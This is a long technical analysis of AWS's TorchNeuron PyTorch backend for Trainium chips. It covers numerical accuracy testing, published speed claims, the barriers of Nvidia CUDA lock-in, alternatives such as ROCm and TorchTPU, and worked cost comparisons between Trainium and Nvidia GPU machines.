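Chips normally add up the products in a matrix multiplication in float32, so the differences there are much smaller. Some remain because a Trainium chip and a GPU split the sum into different pieces. The two chips may also use different methods to compute functions such as exponentials, and their compilers may combine different operators into single operations.

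A tiny numerical difference can change the text a language model produces. Suppose the model's two best candidates for the next token have scores of 12.5 and 12.4375, which are adjacent values in bfloat16. If one chip rounds the first score down one step and the second up one step, the scores swap and the model picks the other token. Each later token depends on the earlier ones, so the two chips' answers may have little in common from there on, even though neither chip's arithmetic is wrong.

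Comparing the scores, called logits, is therefore better than comparing the finished text. The tester gives both chips the same fixed text and compares the logits at every position, so one changed choice can't affect the rest. In August, AWS added a logit-checking tool to its vLLM plug-in. The tool can also record tensors inside the model and analyse the KV cache, which helps find where a difference begins.

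### Telling rounding from an error

Testers need a rule for how much difference to accept. PyTorch's function for comparing tensors, `torch.testing.assert_close`, accepts a result if

|result − expected| ≤ a + r × |expected|

where *a* is an absolute tolerance and *r* a relative one. For bfloat16, the defaults are *a* = 0.00001 and *r* = 0.016. The example layer's first output is 4, so the result can differ by about 0.064. A result of 4.0625, two rounding steps away, passes, and the next possible number, 4.09375, fails. For float32, the tolerance on the same output is only about 0.000015.

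The default tolerances are too strict for numbers close to zero. If the expected value is 0.001, the tolerance for bfloat16 is 0.000026, but an error of 0.001 wouldn't affect most models when their other values are around 1. Testers often have to raise the absolute tolerance, and raising it too far may hide real errors.

It helps to have a third result to compare with, from the same model at higher precision on a CPU. A GPU running in bfloat16 will differ from this reference by some amount. If Trainium differs by a similar amount, rounding is the likely explanation. A few other signs also help:

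| Check | Rounding | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the run in float32 | The difference almost disappears | It stays about the same |
| Look at where the differences are | Scattered over the tensor | In one block, such as the edge of a tile |
| Compare layer by layer | The difference grows slowly | It jumps at one layer |
| Change the input's length | Little effect | The difference may appear only at some lengths |

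The first check works because float32 rounds about 65,000 times more finely than bfloat16. It requires the compiler to calculate in float32, so testers should make sure no setting converts the numbers to a shorter format.

A team whose data includes large identification numbers should test its integers separately. AWS planned to make the Neuron Compiler handle 64-bit integers natively by default in October, but postponed the change to the next release. Until then, the compiler converts them to a smaller type by default, and TorchNeuron runs them natively only for some operators. The largest number that fits in a 32-bit integer is 2,147,483,647, so a customer number of 3 billion would come out badly wrong.

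Amazon's engineers also compared whole training runs, using the same script on a conventional chip and on Trainium and changing only the setting that selects the chip. Woollacott reports that the model "learned the same things at the same rate" on both. This is good evidence of correctness, because training combines thousands of forward and backward passes, and a serious error in either would probably show.

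Still, this is one script, and "the same rate" most likely means that the model's error fell equally with each training step. If so, the result doesn't show that training took equally long, because one chip could take twice as long as another over each step.

A team that repeats the test should expect the weights on the two chips to drift apart, because small differences accumulate over thousands of steps. The losses should stay close, and the team can find out how close by training several times on the GPU with different seeds. If five such runs end with a loss between 2.31 and 2.35, a final loss of 2.33 on Trainium would be no reason for concern, but 2.42 would be.

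### The speed figures and their baselines

These are the main published figures for running models faster on Trainium:

| What became faster | Gain | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Serving GPT-OSS-120B, October | Up to 2.5 times the throughput | Neuron 2.32, from August |
| Serving Qwen3-VL-32B, October | Up to 38% more throughput | Neuron 2.32 |
| Serving GPT-OSS, August | Up to 50% more throughput | The previous release of vLLM Neuron |
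| Serving Qwen3-VL-32B, August | Up to 25% more throughput | The previous release of vLLM Neuron |
| Loading large NEFFs, October | Up to 6.7 times faster | Earlier Neuron software |
| Qwen3 30B-A3B with contest kernels | About 4 times the throughput | The contest's starting model |
| Generating a video with LTX-2.5 | About 14 times faster | The first version that worked |

The first five results come from AWS. Throughput is the total number of tokens a server produces per second for all its users. "Up to" means that AWS reported its best result, and gains may be smaller at other batch sizes or text lengths.

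The GPT-OSS figure measures the combined effect of TorchNeuron and other software changes. vLLM Neuron's October release switched its default from the XLA path to native `torch.compile`, but it also updated the compiler and vLLM. The plug-in's new model runner probably didn't affect the figure, because it doesn't handle mixture-of-experts models such as GPT-OSS by default.

The contest took place before TorchNeuron's public beta. Amazon (2026) asked teams to speed up a Qwen3 model without making it less accurate, first on one Trainium2 chip and then, for the best 15 teams, on one Trainium3 chip. The top teams wrote NKI kernels that cut latency by about 75%. This is the same improvement as the fourfold throughput, since a job that takes a quarter of the time can run four times as often. Most users running unmodified PyTorch code will get less out of the chips than these skilled programmers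 did.

None of the baselines in the table is an Nvidia GPU, so the speedups don't show how Trainium compares with Nvidia's chips. Suppose the new software raises a Trainium server's output from 1,000 to 2,500 tokens per second, a 2.5-fold gain. The server would now be faster than a comparable GPU server that produces 2,000 tokens per second, but only a quarter as fast as one that produces 10,000.

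A large gain also suggests that the earlier software was slow. If the hardware and number format were the same, the August software got at most 40% of the throughput the machine could deliver in that test. Very slow software is often easy to speed up, so a run of large gains is normal for a young product. Nvidia's software has already had years of such improvements, so its new releases may bring smaller gains even if its chips are faster.

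### A measured example: ten seconds of video

The most detailed report from an early user covers LTX-2.5, a Lightricks model that generates video and sound together. Corvoysier tried it with five days left on Hugging Face's borrowed machine. Corvoysier reports that by the end, generating a ten-second clip on half of the machine took 22 to 23 seconds once the models were loaded.

oaoage's *LTX-2.5* (2026), a Japanese summary of the project, gives more of the measurements:

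| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Whole ten-second clip | 5 minutes 20 seconds | 22 to 23 seconds |
| Picture size | 960 × 544 | 2048 × 1024 |
| Work on the host computer | About 280 seconds | 8 seconds |
| Decoding the video | 357 seconds | 1.6 seconds |
| Memory per core | 22.96 GiB | 10.2 GiB |

The final version is 14 times as fast and produces four times as many pixels per frame, so the gain per pixel is nearly 57-fold if the frame rate is the same. (The "before" figures can't all come from one run, because decoding alone took longer than the whole first clip.)

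The first version produced a video, so it would have passed a compatibility test, but it was too slow for most uses. A faster accelerator would not have shortened the 280 seconds spent on the host computer, so the chip isn't always the bottleneck.

The final version used 32 cores in eight groups of four. It divided the clip's data into eight parts, one for each group, and each group split every layer among its four cores by tensor parallelism. Judging by the memory figures, each of these cores is the usual pair of physical cores, so the clip needed eight Trainium3 chips.

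For comparison, oaoage reports that the post gives 23.7 seconds for a ten-second 1080p clip from LTX's own paid service. The two picture sizes have almost the same number of pixels. This is the closest thing to an outside comparison, and it suggests that Trainium3 can run the model at a practical speed. It doesn't compare two chips, though, because the service may use more or fewer accelerators, different quality settings, or a different number format, and its time may include waiting for a free machine.

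A usable film also takes longer to make than the speed of a single clip suggests. LTX-2.5 often gets details wrong, so each shot may need several attempts, and oaoage notes that the results are only meant as drafts. These limits come from the model and would be the same on a GPU.

### What a fair comparison with Nvidia would measure

As of early December 2026, no outside party appears to have published a direct speed comparison between TorchNeuron and an Nvidia GPU. Chen and Patel promise an article with microbenchmarks of Trainium3. Microbenchmarks time small operations, such as one matrix multiplication, so they can show how close the chip comes to its theoretical speed. They are less useful for judging the speed of a whole model, which also depends on communication between chips and time spent on the CPU.

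GPT-OSS-120B would be a good choice for a serving test, because vLLM runs it on both Amazon's and Nvidia's hardware. Each machine should use its best available software, since running the GPU without its usual fast kernels, or Trainium in eager mode, would make the comparison unfair. Both machines should receive the same recorded requests, and the testers should check the quality of the answers, because a shorter number format can make a chip look faster while making its answers less accurate.

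The test also needs a minimum speed for each user. Suppose one machine serves 200 people at 50 tokens per second each, for a total of 10,000 tokens per second. Another serves 600 people at 20 tokens per second each, for a total of 12,000. The second has higher throughput, but it can't serve that many users if the service promises each of them 30 tokens per second. A fair comparison takes each machine's total throughput at the largest load where every user still gets the promised speed, and divides it by the machine's rental price. Timing should begin after compilation and warm-up, with startup time reported separately.

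The best way to compare training on two machines is to measure how long each takes to reach the same loss and how much that costs. Steps per second can mislead if the machines use different batch sizes. Both should train in the same number format.

A team that has only a Trainium machine can still judge how well the software uses the chip. Training a dense language model takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight for each token, leaving out attention:

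share of peak = 6 × weights × tokens per second ÷ peak speed

If one Trainium3 chip processes 5,000 tokens per second for a model with 8 billion weights, it performs 240 teraflops. That is 36% of its 16-bit peak of 671, so better software could raise the share. The same calculation for a GPU shows how well Nvidia's software uses the chip. A GPU with a lower share can still be faster if its peak is high enough, so the choice depends on time and cost.

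## What keeps developers on Nvidia chips, and what TorchNeuron changes

Speed and price are only part of the choice between chips. A company may also stay with Nvidia because leaving would mean rewriting code, replacing tools and retraining engineers. Economists call this lock-in. Nvidia's lock-in has several parts, and TorchNeuron affects some of them much more than others:

| What ties a developer to Nvidia | What TorchNeuron does about it |
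|---|---|
| Model code | Removes most of the barrier for standard PyTorch |
| Custom kernels | Leaves it |
| Tuned libraries | Lowers it |
| Communication software | Removes it for standard operations, leaves it for custom code |
| Debugging and monitoring tools | Lowers it |
| Trained staff | Lowers it for PyTorch users, leaves it for kernel engineers |
| Hardware to buy, rent from many clouds or use on a desk | Leaves it |

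### The barriers one by one

TorchNeuron makes the biggest difference to model code. A program that uses only standard PyTorch needs an edit or two, and its developer no longer has to learn XLA's special functions. The same is true of programs built on Hugging Face's libraries. According to PyTorchKR, TRL, a library for fine-tuning language models, also treats Trainium as an ordinary device. The main exceptions are programs that rely on unsupported operators or varying input shapes.

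Someone still has to rewrite custom kernels in NKI. How much this matters depends on a kernel's share of the running time, which can be far larger than its share of the code. Suppose a program has 5,000 lines, of which 200 are a CUDA attention kernel that takes 40 of the 100 milliseconds in each step. On Trainium, the other 4,800 lines run just as fast, but the standard attention function that replaces the kernel takes three times as long. Each step now takes 60 + 120 = 180 milliseconds, which is 80% longer, even though 96% of the code moved with almost no effort.

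Nvidia's tuned libraries, such as cuBLAS and cuDNN, spare most developers from writing kernels. On Trainium, the Neuron Compiler and the NKI Library do that job. AWS added 22 kernels to the library in May, bringing the total added between May and October to 74 (AWS, 2026). The library is growing fast, but AWS still calls most of the recent kernels experimental. Nvidia also has libraries for decoding video, processing large tables of data and solving the equations in engineering simulations. A company that uses its GPUs for these tasks as well as AI can't move all its work to Trainium with a PyTorch backend.

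For communication between chips, most PyTorch programs need to change only the line that names Nvidia's NCCL library. A compiled program can use at most 16 communicators, which are groups of devices that exchange data. AWS raised that limit from 12 in August 2026, and most programs need only a few. Moving to Trainium is harder for teams that use custom communication code. DeepSeek's DeepEP library, for example, sends tokens between experts with CUDA kernels, which can't run on a Trainium chip.

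Python's debugger and PyTorch's profiler work on both Nvidia and Trainium chips. Developers who need more detail have to switch from Nvidia's Nsight tools to Neuron Explorer, which came out of beta in April, according to AWS. Since October, Neuron Explorer has been able to show which line of Python reserved each part of the chip's memory, which helps when a program runs out of memory. Another new tool, Neuron Observer, detects faults in under a second and identifies the machine or chip responsible, but it is still in beta.

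Companies often build their own monitoring on top of such tools, and Amazon's are still changing. In October AWS moved most of its driver's status files. In the next release it will replace the output format of `neuron-ls`, the command that lists a machine's chips. Scripts that read either will need updates.

Staff who use PyTorch need little retraining, but CUDA kernel engineers have to learn a new language, NKI, and a very different chip. CUDA is almost two decades old, many universities teach it, and anyone with a suitable gaming PC can practise it. NKI is much newer, though beginners can practise on Amazon's CPU simulator. They can also get help from Amazon's NKI agents, which are built for coding tools such as Claude Code and Kiro (AWS, 2026).

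It will be harder for Amazon to attract a community. SemiAnalysis argues that outside developers, more than Nvidia's own engineers, created CUDA's advantage. These developers publish libraries, report bugs and answer each other's questions, which makes CUDA more useful to the next developer. According to SemiAnalysis, AMD came to the same conclusion in January 2025, when it set up a team to work with outside developers. Amazon's community was still very small in May 2026, when AWS's GitHub page showed that 59 people had starred (bookmarked) the NKI Library. That number may have grown a lot since, because TorchNeuron was still a private beta then.

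TorchNeuron doesn't make the hardware easier to get. Companies can rent Nvidia's GPUs from all the large clouds and many small ones, or buy them for their own data centres, and a student can buy one in a shop. Trainium is available only from AWS, so even a simple speed test requires renting a machine there. AWS has installed it only in some regions, so a company whose data must stay in a particular country may not be able to use it.

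### The dispute over PyTorch and CUDA

If most developers write PyTorch and never write CUDA code, it seems any chip with a good PyTorch backend could replace Nvidia's. SemiAnalysis made this case in early 2023. It argued that Nvidia had let Meta and OpenAI take control of the software that AI developers use. Meta had created PyTorch, and the new version 2.0 could break down some 2,000 operators into about 250 simpler ones, leaving chipmakers far fewer to support. OpenAI had developed Triton, which let people write fast GPU kernels without CUDA. SemiAnalysis predicted that CUDA would no longer be the default software for machine learning and that Nvidia's advantage would be "permanently weakened".

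Meta and Amazon take a similar view today. Meta's van Greunen says in the launch post that developers should have "a consistent experience across hardware platforms". AWS argues in its conference slides that language model serving "has matured beyond single-vendor solutions". Both companies would gain from less dependence on a single vendor, because Meta buys accelerators in huge numbers and wants more suppliers, while Amazon sells an alternative to Nvidia's chips.

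Others think Nvidia's advantage lies mainly below PyTorch, in the kernels and libraries that make a program fast. Frontier's *AWS TorchNeuron Opens PyTorch to Trainium. NVIDIA’s Hardest Lock-In Survives* (2026), an analysis for IT executives, accepts that Amazon has removed an important obstacle but argues that CUDA kernels, gaps in the beta and the economics of running the chips still decide whether a company can switch. ServerNews' *Без CUDA никуда?* (2026), a Russian summary of an article from the investment site The Motley Fool, is more optimistic about Nvidia's rivals. It still warns that a program that runs easily on Trainium may run slower than on a GPU, because PyTorch's developers have optimized PyTorch for Nvidia's hardware.

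Dylan Patel, who founded SemiAnalysis, now offers a third explanation in Sequoia Capital's podcast episode *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis*. He argues that the CUDA advantage "was never really about CUDA", because AI companies design their models to suit particular chips. DeepSeek, for instance, shaped the experts in its models for Nvidia's Hopper GPUs, and Google's TPUs struggle to run them.

A model's design can favour one chip over another. Suppose a layer adds up 192 products for each output. Trainium's Tensor engine processes such sums in blocks of up to 128, so it needs two passes. The second pass is only half full, which wastes a quarter of the engine's capacity across the two. A chip that works in blocks of 64 needs three passes and wastes nothing. Both chips would have been fully used if the designers had chosen 256 products. No PyTorch backend can correct this, because the size is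 part of the trained model.

Nvidia also says that its advantage goes beyond the chip. Phillips (2026) reports in *Forget the Chip Itself* that Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, spent most of a May 2026 earnings call arguing that the chip was no longer the company's most important asset. In November 2025, when Google's TPUs were attracting large customers, Nvidia said that only its platform could run every AI model wherever computing takes place. It also called its GPUs more versatile than chips designed for particular AI frameworks or functions. Nvidia has an interest in persuading customers that a cheaper chip alone doesn't justify a move, but its point about versatility is fair, because Amazon's serving programs support only short lists of models.

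The 2023 forecast was right about how developers work. PyTorch is the standard framework, and `torch.compile` generates Triton kernels for GPUs automatically. Nvidia has still kept its lead, and in *Jensen Huang or Not, NVIDIA Is Still the One to Beat*, Rike and Buchanan (2026) expect the company to be hard to stop even without Huang. Most developers therefore seem to need PyTorch in order to switch from Nvidia, but PyTorch alone doesn't seem to be enough.

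The largest AI companies are an exception. They can switch to Trainium with little need for TorchNeuron because they have enough kernel engineers to get past the barriers below PyTorch. According to SemiAnalysis, Anthropic runs its models on Trainium with its own inference engine and only custom NKI kernels. TorchNeuron matters more to teams that can't afford to develop custom kernels and whose models consist of standard operators.

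### ROCm, TorchTPU and Triton

Developers who want to leave CUDA can also use AMD's or Google's chips, which support PyTorch, or use Triton to write kernels for several companies' GPUs.

ROCm, AMD's counterpart to CUDA, requires the fewest code changes. PyTorch's ROCm version deliberately keeps the device name `cuda` for AMD's GPUs, so `model.to("cuda")` works unedited once a developer installs that version. `torch.compile` doesn't need a new backend name either, because TorchInductor can generate code for AMD's chips.

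CUDA kernels are also easier to move to AMD than to Trainium. AMD's kernel language, HIP, is so similar to CUDA that the short ReLU kernel shown earlier would compile in it unchanged. AMD's conversion tools rename the Nvidia functions in the surrounding code, changing `cudaMalloc` to `hipMalloc`, for example. The attention package `flash_attn` also has an AMD version. Some converted kernels still need work. Nvidia's GPUs run threads in groups of 32, while AMD's MI300 chips run them in groups of 64, so a kernel that assumes groups of 32 may be slow or give wrong results.

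AMD's experience is the best available test of whether PyTorch compatibility is enough to win developers from Nvidia. Its GPUs had accepted PyTorch code for years, but in December 2024 SemiAnalysis wrote that AMD had no chance of closing the gap with Nvidia because its software was broken. It also reported that PyTorch's automated tests didn't run on a single MI300X, AMD's leading AI chip at the time. A change to PyTorch could therefore break something on AMD's chips without anyone noticing until a user complained. Lisa Su, AMD's chief executive, acknowledged many gaps in the software, called ROCm, and promised to improve it.

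Shan, Nishball and Xie (2026) found in *Can AMD break the CUDA Moat?* that AMD's software had clearly improved by July 2026, though they still criticized the unstable machines that its engineers had to use. AMD needed well over a year of software fixes, even though its GPUs resemble Nvidia's and developers didn't have to change the device name in their code. Amazon's chip is less familiar and its backend is newer, but it has already invested heavily in automated testing, which AMD neglected.

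Google's TorchTPU is closer to TorchNeuron. It also registers its chip through PrivateUse1, and Google released it as open source in October 2026, the same month as Amazon's beta. According to ServerNews, PyTorch programs need only minimal changes. Developers with CUDA kernels have to rewrite them, usually in Pallas, Google's kernel language for TPUs. Moving code to either company's chip also makes it easier to move to the other's. Once a team has replaced every `cuda` with `torch.accelerator` to try Trainium, the same code is nearly ready for a TPU.

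Triton replaces CUDA only as the language for writing kernels, so a developer who uses it still needs a PyTorch backend for the chip. Triton kernels run on AMD's GPUs but not on Trainium, so this part of SemiAnalysis's 2023 argument applies much more to AMD than to Amazon. A team that moved its kernels from CUDA to Triton to depend less on Nvidia would have to rewrite them again for Trainium.

| | What happens to PyTorch code | What happens to CUDA kernels | Where the hardware is available |
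|---|---|---|---|
| ROCm | Keeps the name `cuda` | Convert with AMD's tools, then test and tune | Several clouds, or buy it |
| TorchTPU | Change the device, with few other edits | Rewrite, usually in Pallas | Google's cloud, and direct sales to some companies |
| TorchNeuron | Change the device, and name the backend when compiling | Rewrite in NKI | AWS |
| Triton | No change | Rewrite in Triton | Wherever there are Nvidia, AMD or Intel GPUs |

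AMD is therefore the easiest option for a team with many CUDA kernels to switch to. A team with none can switch to any of the three backends with roughly the same small effort, and its choice depends on which chip runs its model best for the money.

### Which parts of Amazon's software are open source

Anyone can read and change TorchNeuron's code, but TorchNeuron is only the top layer of what a program needs to run on Trainium. AWS has published some of the layers below it:

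| Layer | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| TorchNeuron, the PyTorch backend | Open source, Apache 2.0 licence |
| Graph compiler (`neuronx-cc`) | Apparently closed |
| NKI compiler | Open source according to AWS, but missing from its current list of repositories |
| Neuron Runtime | Apparently closed |
| Driver | Open source, GPL 2.0 licence |

AWS describes the NKI compiler, driver, kernel library and PyTorch integration as "fully open-sourced" on its Neuron product page, and says it is still moving more of the software to open source. It doesn't mention the graph compiler or the runtime there, and AWS's *Neuron Open Source Repositories and Contribution*, which lists the projects that accept outside contributions, doesn't include them either.

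The NKI compiler's open-source status is unclear. AWS called it open source in December 2025, when it was still in private beta. An earlier version of AWS's *Neuron Open Source Repositories and Contribution* linked to a repository for the NKI language, but the current version doesn't. AWS may publish the compiler's code without accepting contributions to it. Developers who need to read or change this code may want to find the repository before they commit to Trainium.

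Amazon plans to open-source the graph compiler. In December 2025, SemiAnalysis described a two-phase plan. The first phase covered the PyTorch backend, the NKI compiler, and the kernel and communication libraries. The second was to cover the graph compiler and the software for JAX, Google's framework.

The graph compiler is the most important closed part, because every model passes through it. If TorchNeuron can't translate an operator into StableHLO, an outside developer can write the missing translation, test it and offer it to Amazon, or use it privately the same day. But if the compiler turns a correct translation into a faulty program, the developer can only report the bug and look for a workaround, and may have to wait until the next release for a fix. AWS's October bug fixes show that such compiler errors are a real risk.

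For the same reason, an open backend gives customers little protection if AWS withdraws support for a chip, as it has begun to do with the first Trainium. Customers could keep an old version of TorchNeuron working with new versions of PyTorch, but they couldn't add new operations to the compiler or fix its bugs.

Nvidia's software is no more open than Amazon's in the parts that matter most. PyTorch's CUDA backend, NCCL and part of Nvidia's Linux driver are open source, but cuBLAS and cuDNN are closed. With TorchNeuron, Amazon has opened a layer that was already open for Nvidia chips. AMD has gone further than either company by publishing the source code for most of ROCm, including its compilers and matrix libraries.

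### Dependence on AWS, and the way back

A company that moves from Nvidia's chips to Trainium could end up depending on Amazon instead, and in one respect this dependence is greater, because leaving AWS also means changing chips. The company would then have to test its model's speed and accuracy again. A customer who rents Nvidia GPUs from AWS can run the same program on another cloud that has the same chips and CUDA libraries.

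Amazon plans to sell Trainium chips directly, which should reduce customers' dependence on AWS. A company that buys its own chips will no longer depend on AWS's rental prices or regions, but it will still need Amazon's compiler and its updates. Google is further along with direct sales. It began selling TPU systems to other companies in 2026, and Oracle's cloud will offer TPUs from 2027, according to ServerNews.

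Standard PyTorch code can move back to Nvidia GPUs, which is the best reply to the worry about lock-in. A program that uses `torch.accelerator` needs no change to its device name, and other programs need theirs changed back. The trained weights can move too, because they are ordinary PyTorch tensors. Moving back should be easier than moving to Trainium, because PyTorch's CUDA backend supports more operators and accepts changing input shapes.

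What a team adds for Trainium is harder to take along:

| What the team has | What happens on a return to Nvidia |
|---|---|
| Standard PyTorch code | Works after a change of device, or without one |
| Saved weights | Load as usual, with the GPU as the new location |
| The setting that makes `neuron` the compiler backend | Remove it |
| Compiled NEFFs | Discard them |
| Models ported to vLLM Neuron | Use standard vLLM if it supports the model |
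| NKI kernels | Replace them with GPU kernels |
| Scripts built on Amazon's monitoring tools | Rewrite them |

NKI kernels are the most serious item because, according to AWS's FAQ, they use the instruction set of Amazon's chips directly. The more a team tunes its model for Trainium, the more of these kernels it is likely to have. Patel's argument about model design also applies here. A model with layer sizes chosen to suit Trainium will still run on a GPU, though perhaps less efficiently than one designed for GPUs.

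Teams can limit the problem by keeping a standard version of every custom operation. For the matrix multiplication kernel from earlier, a short function is enough:

```python
def matmul(x, w):
    if x.device.type == "neuron":
        from my_nki_kernels import fast_matmul
        return fast_matmul(x, w)     # Amazon's chips only
    return x @ w                     # any other device
```

The rest of the model calls `matmul` and contains no references to NKI. The import is inside the `if` because a machine without Amazon's software can't load the NKI file. On a GPU, the last line uses Nvidia's own tuned kernel, so the team loses little by moving back. For attention, the standard version would be PyTorch's built-in function, which also has fast GPU kernels. If an unusual operation has only a slow standard version, the team has to write a GPU kernel to return at full speed. Running the model's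 tests on a rented GPU every few weeks would show whether the team can still move back.

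## What switching costs, and who already uses Trainium

A team that can run its model on either company's chips can choose between them by cost. The hourly price alone doesn't settle it, because a machine at half the price saves nothing if it works at half the speed. Buyers need the cost of each unit of work, such as a million tokens:

cost per unit of work = price per hour ÷ units of work per hour

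The saving also has to cover the engineering work of moving:

months to recover the cost = engineering cost ÷ monthly saving

### A worked example

AWS sells Capacity Blocks, which are prepaid reservations of AI machines for a fixed period. In August 2026, AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing* listed a full-size Trn2 machine with 16 Trainium2 chips at $35.76 an hour in Ohio, and a p5en machine with eight Nvidia H200 GPUs at $54.92. It listed no price for Trn3. AWS planned to revise the prices in October.

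Trn2 cost 65% as much as the p5en, so it was the cheaper choice for any job on which it reached more than 65% of the p5en's speed. Suppose that the p5en generates 20,000 tokens per second, or 72 million an hour. All the speeds in this table are assumptions:

| Machine | Tokens per second | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| p5en | 20,000 | $0.76 |
| Trn2, equally fast | 20,000 | $0.50 |
| Trn2, 80% as fast | 16,000 | $0.62 |
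| Trn2, 65% as fast | 13,000 | $0.76 |
| Trn2, half as fast | 10,000 | $0.99 |

Trn2 saves a third of the cost in the best case and adds 30% in the worst.

Judging by peak ratings, Trn2 should easily reach 65% of the p5en's speed. Its 16 chips have a combined 16-bit peak of 10,672 teraflops, while the p5en's eight H200s have 7,912, based on Nvidia's rating of 989 each. If a training program reaches 40% of the p5en's peak, Trn2 breaks even on cost at 19% of its own. Amazon's software can therefore be much less efficient than Nvidia's and Trn2 can still cost less, at least compared with the p5en and for work that depends mainly on arithmetic.

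Now suppose a company runs eight p5en machines around the clock, and moving to Trn2 would cost $300,000 in engineers' time and testing:

| Speed of Trn2 compared with p5en | Trn2 machines needed | Monthly saving | Time to recover $300,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 8 | $111,900 | 2.7 months |
| 80% | 10 | $59,700 | 5 months |
| 70% | 12 | $7,500 | 40 months |
| 50% | 16 | −$97,000 | Never |

A drop from 80% to 70% turns the move from a good investment into a poor one, so the company should measure its own model's speed on a rented Trn2 machine before paying for the rest.

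A small team has much less to gain. If it uses one p5en machine for a quarter of each month, it spends about $10,000 a month, and a Trn2 machine at 80% of the speed would save it $1,900 of that. Recovering a $300,000 switching cost would take 13 years. But if the team's code is standard PyTorch and the move takes only a week of edits and tests, switching costs $5,000, which the team recovers in under three months. TorchNeuron matters most in this case, because it can cut the engineering cost enough for a small saving to cover it.

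Existing GPU contracts can delay the saving. Aran Khanna of Archera said at re:Invent that AI is forcing cloud customers into multiyear GPU commitments (Stevens, 2026, *Cloud cost management gets insurance backing in the AI era*). A customer with a year left on such a contract has to pay for the GPUs even if they are idle, so switching before it ends would add a second bill.

### How the answer changes with the machine, the contract and the date

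The speed that Trn2 needs depends on which Nvidia machine the buyer would otherwise rent. These are AWS's August block prices in its main US regions:

| Nvidia machine | GPUs | Price per hour | Speed at which Trn2 breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
| p5 | 8 H100 | $41.53 | 86% |
| p5en | 8 H200 | $54.92 | 65% |
| p6-b200 | 8 B200 | $98.84 | 36% |
| p6-b300 | 8 B300 | $112.32 | 32% |

The lower percentages aren't necessarily easier to reach, because the B200 and B300 are much faster than the older GPUs. Saying that Trainium is cheaper "than GPUs" therefore means little without naming the GPU.

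The type of contract can matter more than the choice of chip. Holori, a price tracker, listed the p5en in February 2026 at $39.88 an hour on a one-year plan and $27.34 on a three-year plan. The spot price was $18.82, but AWS can take back spot machines at short notice. Against the three-year price, a Trn2 machine at its August block price would have to be 31% faster than the p5en to break even. Long contracts usually make Trainium cheaper too, so a fair comparison needs both prices on the same terms. A company that runs machines around the clock would normally choose a longer contract than the blocks in the example.

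Prices also change quickly. AWS cut the p5en's on-demand price (the price without any commitment) by up to 26% in June 2025, according to its *Pricing and usage model updates for Amazon EC2 instances* (2025). In January 2026 it raised block prices by about 15%. InfoQ's *AWS Hikes EC2 Capacity Block Rates by 15%* (2026) lists Trn1 and Trn2 among the affected machines, so the increase hardly changed their cost relative to Nvidia's.

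ITPro's *AWS just quietly increased EC2 Capacity Block prices* gives the p5en's new January price as $41.61 in most regions. By August, the price in Ohio was $54.92. At the January price, Trn2 would have needed 86% of the p5en's speed to break even in August, instead of 65%. So part of Trainium's price advantage that month came from higher GPU prices, and that part could disappear if GPU prices fell.

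### Amazon's claims about price and performance

Amazon usually advertises price performance, the amount of work a customer gets per dollar. When AWS launched Trn2 in December 2024, it promised 30–40% better price performance than its P5e and P5en machines, which use H200 GPUs. If the advantage was 35% and Trn2's price stayed the same, a 26% cut in the price of the GPU machines would have eliminated it.

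Buyers can test such a claim by converting it into a speed. At August's block prices, Trn2 would have to do 85–91% as much work per hour as a p5en to deliver 30–40% better price performance. A team that measures 70% on its own model would still save money, but far less than Amazon claims.

CRN's *Amazon Q3 Results* (2025) reports that Jassy wanted Trainium3 to have 40% better price performance than Trainium2, Amazon's previous chip. Whether a customer gets that depends on the type of work. One Trainium2 chip costs $2.24 an hour, so a Trainium3 chip that did twice as much work in an 8-bit format would meet the goal at up to $3.19 an hour. In 16-bit training, the two chips have almost the same peak speed. If arithmetic is the bottleneck there, Trainium3 could cost no more than about $1.61 an hour to meet the goal.

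A year later, Jassy again said that Amazon's own chips offered better price performance, but *Amazon Q3 Earnings* (Millward, 2026) gives no figure. *现金流"烧穿了"！亚马逊电话会* (鲍, 2026) reports a claim from the same call that customers who used Trainium and Graviton saved more than $2 billion in the quarter. Graviton is Amazon's general-purpose processor, which competes with Intel's and AMD's processors rather than with Nvidia's GPUs. The article doesn't divide the saving between the two chips or explain what Amazon compared their prices with, so the figure can't be used to estimate what a PyTorch team would save.

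There is apparently no independent estimate of what it costs to run a model on Trainium with TorchNeuron compared with running it on an Nvidia GPU. Prices are public, but an estimate also requires measured speeds on both, and nobody outside Amazon appears to have published those.

### The largest customers

OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to use far more Trainium capacity than anyone else. On 27 February 2026, Amazon announced that OpenAI would use 2 gigawatts of Trainium capacity through AWS. On 20 April, it announced that Anthropic would secure up to 5 gigawatts of current and future Trainium chips to train and run its models. *20260715 AWS Trainium / Neuron SDK 最新アップデート* (Tokoyo, 2026), a set of AWS slides, lists both agreements.

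Two gigawatts of electrical power is roughly the output of two large nuclear reactors. Amazon will supply the capacity in these agreements over several years, and the 5-gigawatt figure is a maximum. Anthropic was already a very large user. According to the slides, AWS installed more than a million Trainium chips in 2025 for Project Rainier, a cluster that Jassy described that year as specific to Anthropic.

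These agreements are weaker evidence of Trainium's quality than they may seem, because Amazon invests in both companies. It announced a further $5 billion investment in Anthropic together with that company's agreement, and the OpenAI agreement was part of a partnership that included an investment. Anthropic also buys Nvidia systems (Ehsan, 2026, *Amazon Says It Will Start Selling Its AI Chips to Other Companies*). Still, a company that trains its main products on Trainium has to make the chip work well, regardless of who its investors are.

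Other customers are much smaller. Uber began a Trainium3 pilot in April. In June, Pinterest committed to spend $4 billion with AWS through 2031 and said it would train and run AI models on Trainium and Graviton.

### Why the largest customers need TorchNeuron least

OpenAI and Anthropic made their agreements months before TorchNeuron's public beta. They may have had access to the private version, but they also have engineers who can program the chips directly, and Anthropic's engineers already do.

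For a company as large as Anthropic, it's worth paying engineers to write better kernels. Ehsan writes that Anthropic has reportedly pledged to spend more than $100 billion with AWS over ten years, or about $10 billion a year. If better kernels reduced the capacity it needed by 1%, it would save $100 million a year, enough to pay 200 engineers $500,000 each. A company that spends $1 million a year would save only $10,000, enough to pay one such engineer for about a week.

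Small companies and university researchers therefore rely on whatever speed the Neuron Compiler and the ready-made kernels provide. If a model runs badly on Trainium, they are more likely to go back to a GPU than to write a kernel. AWS divides its customers similarly on its Neuron product page, offering researchers unmodified PyTorch and offering performance engineers control over individual chip instructions through NKI.

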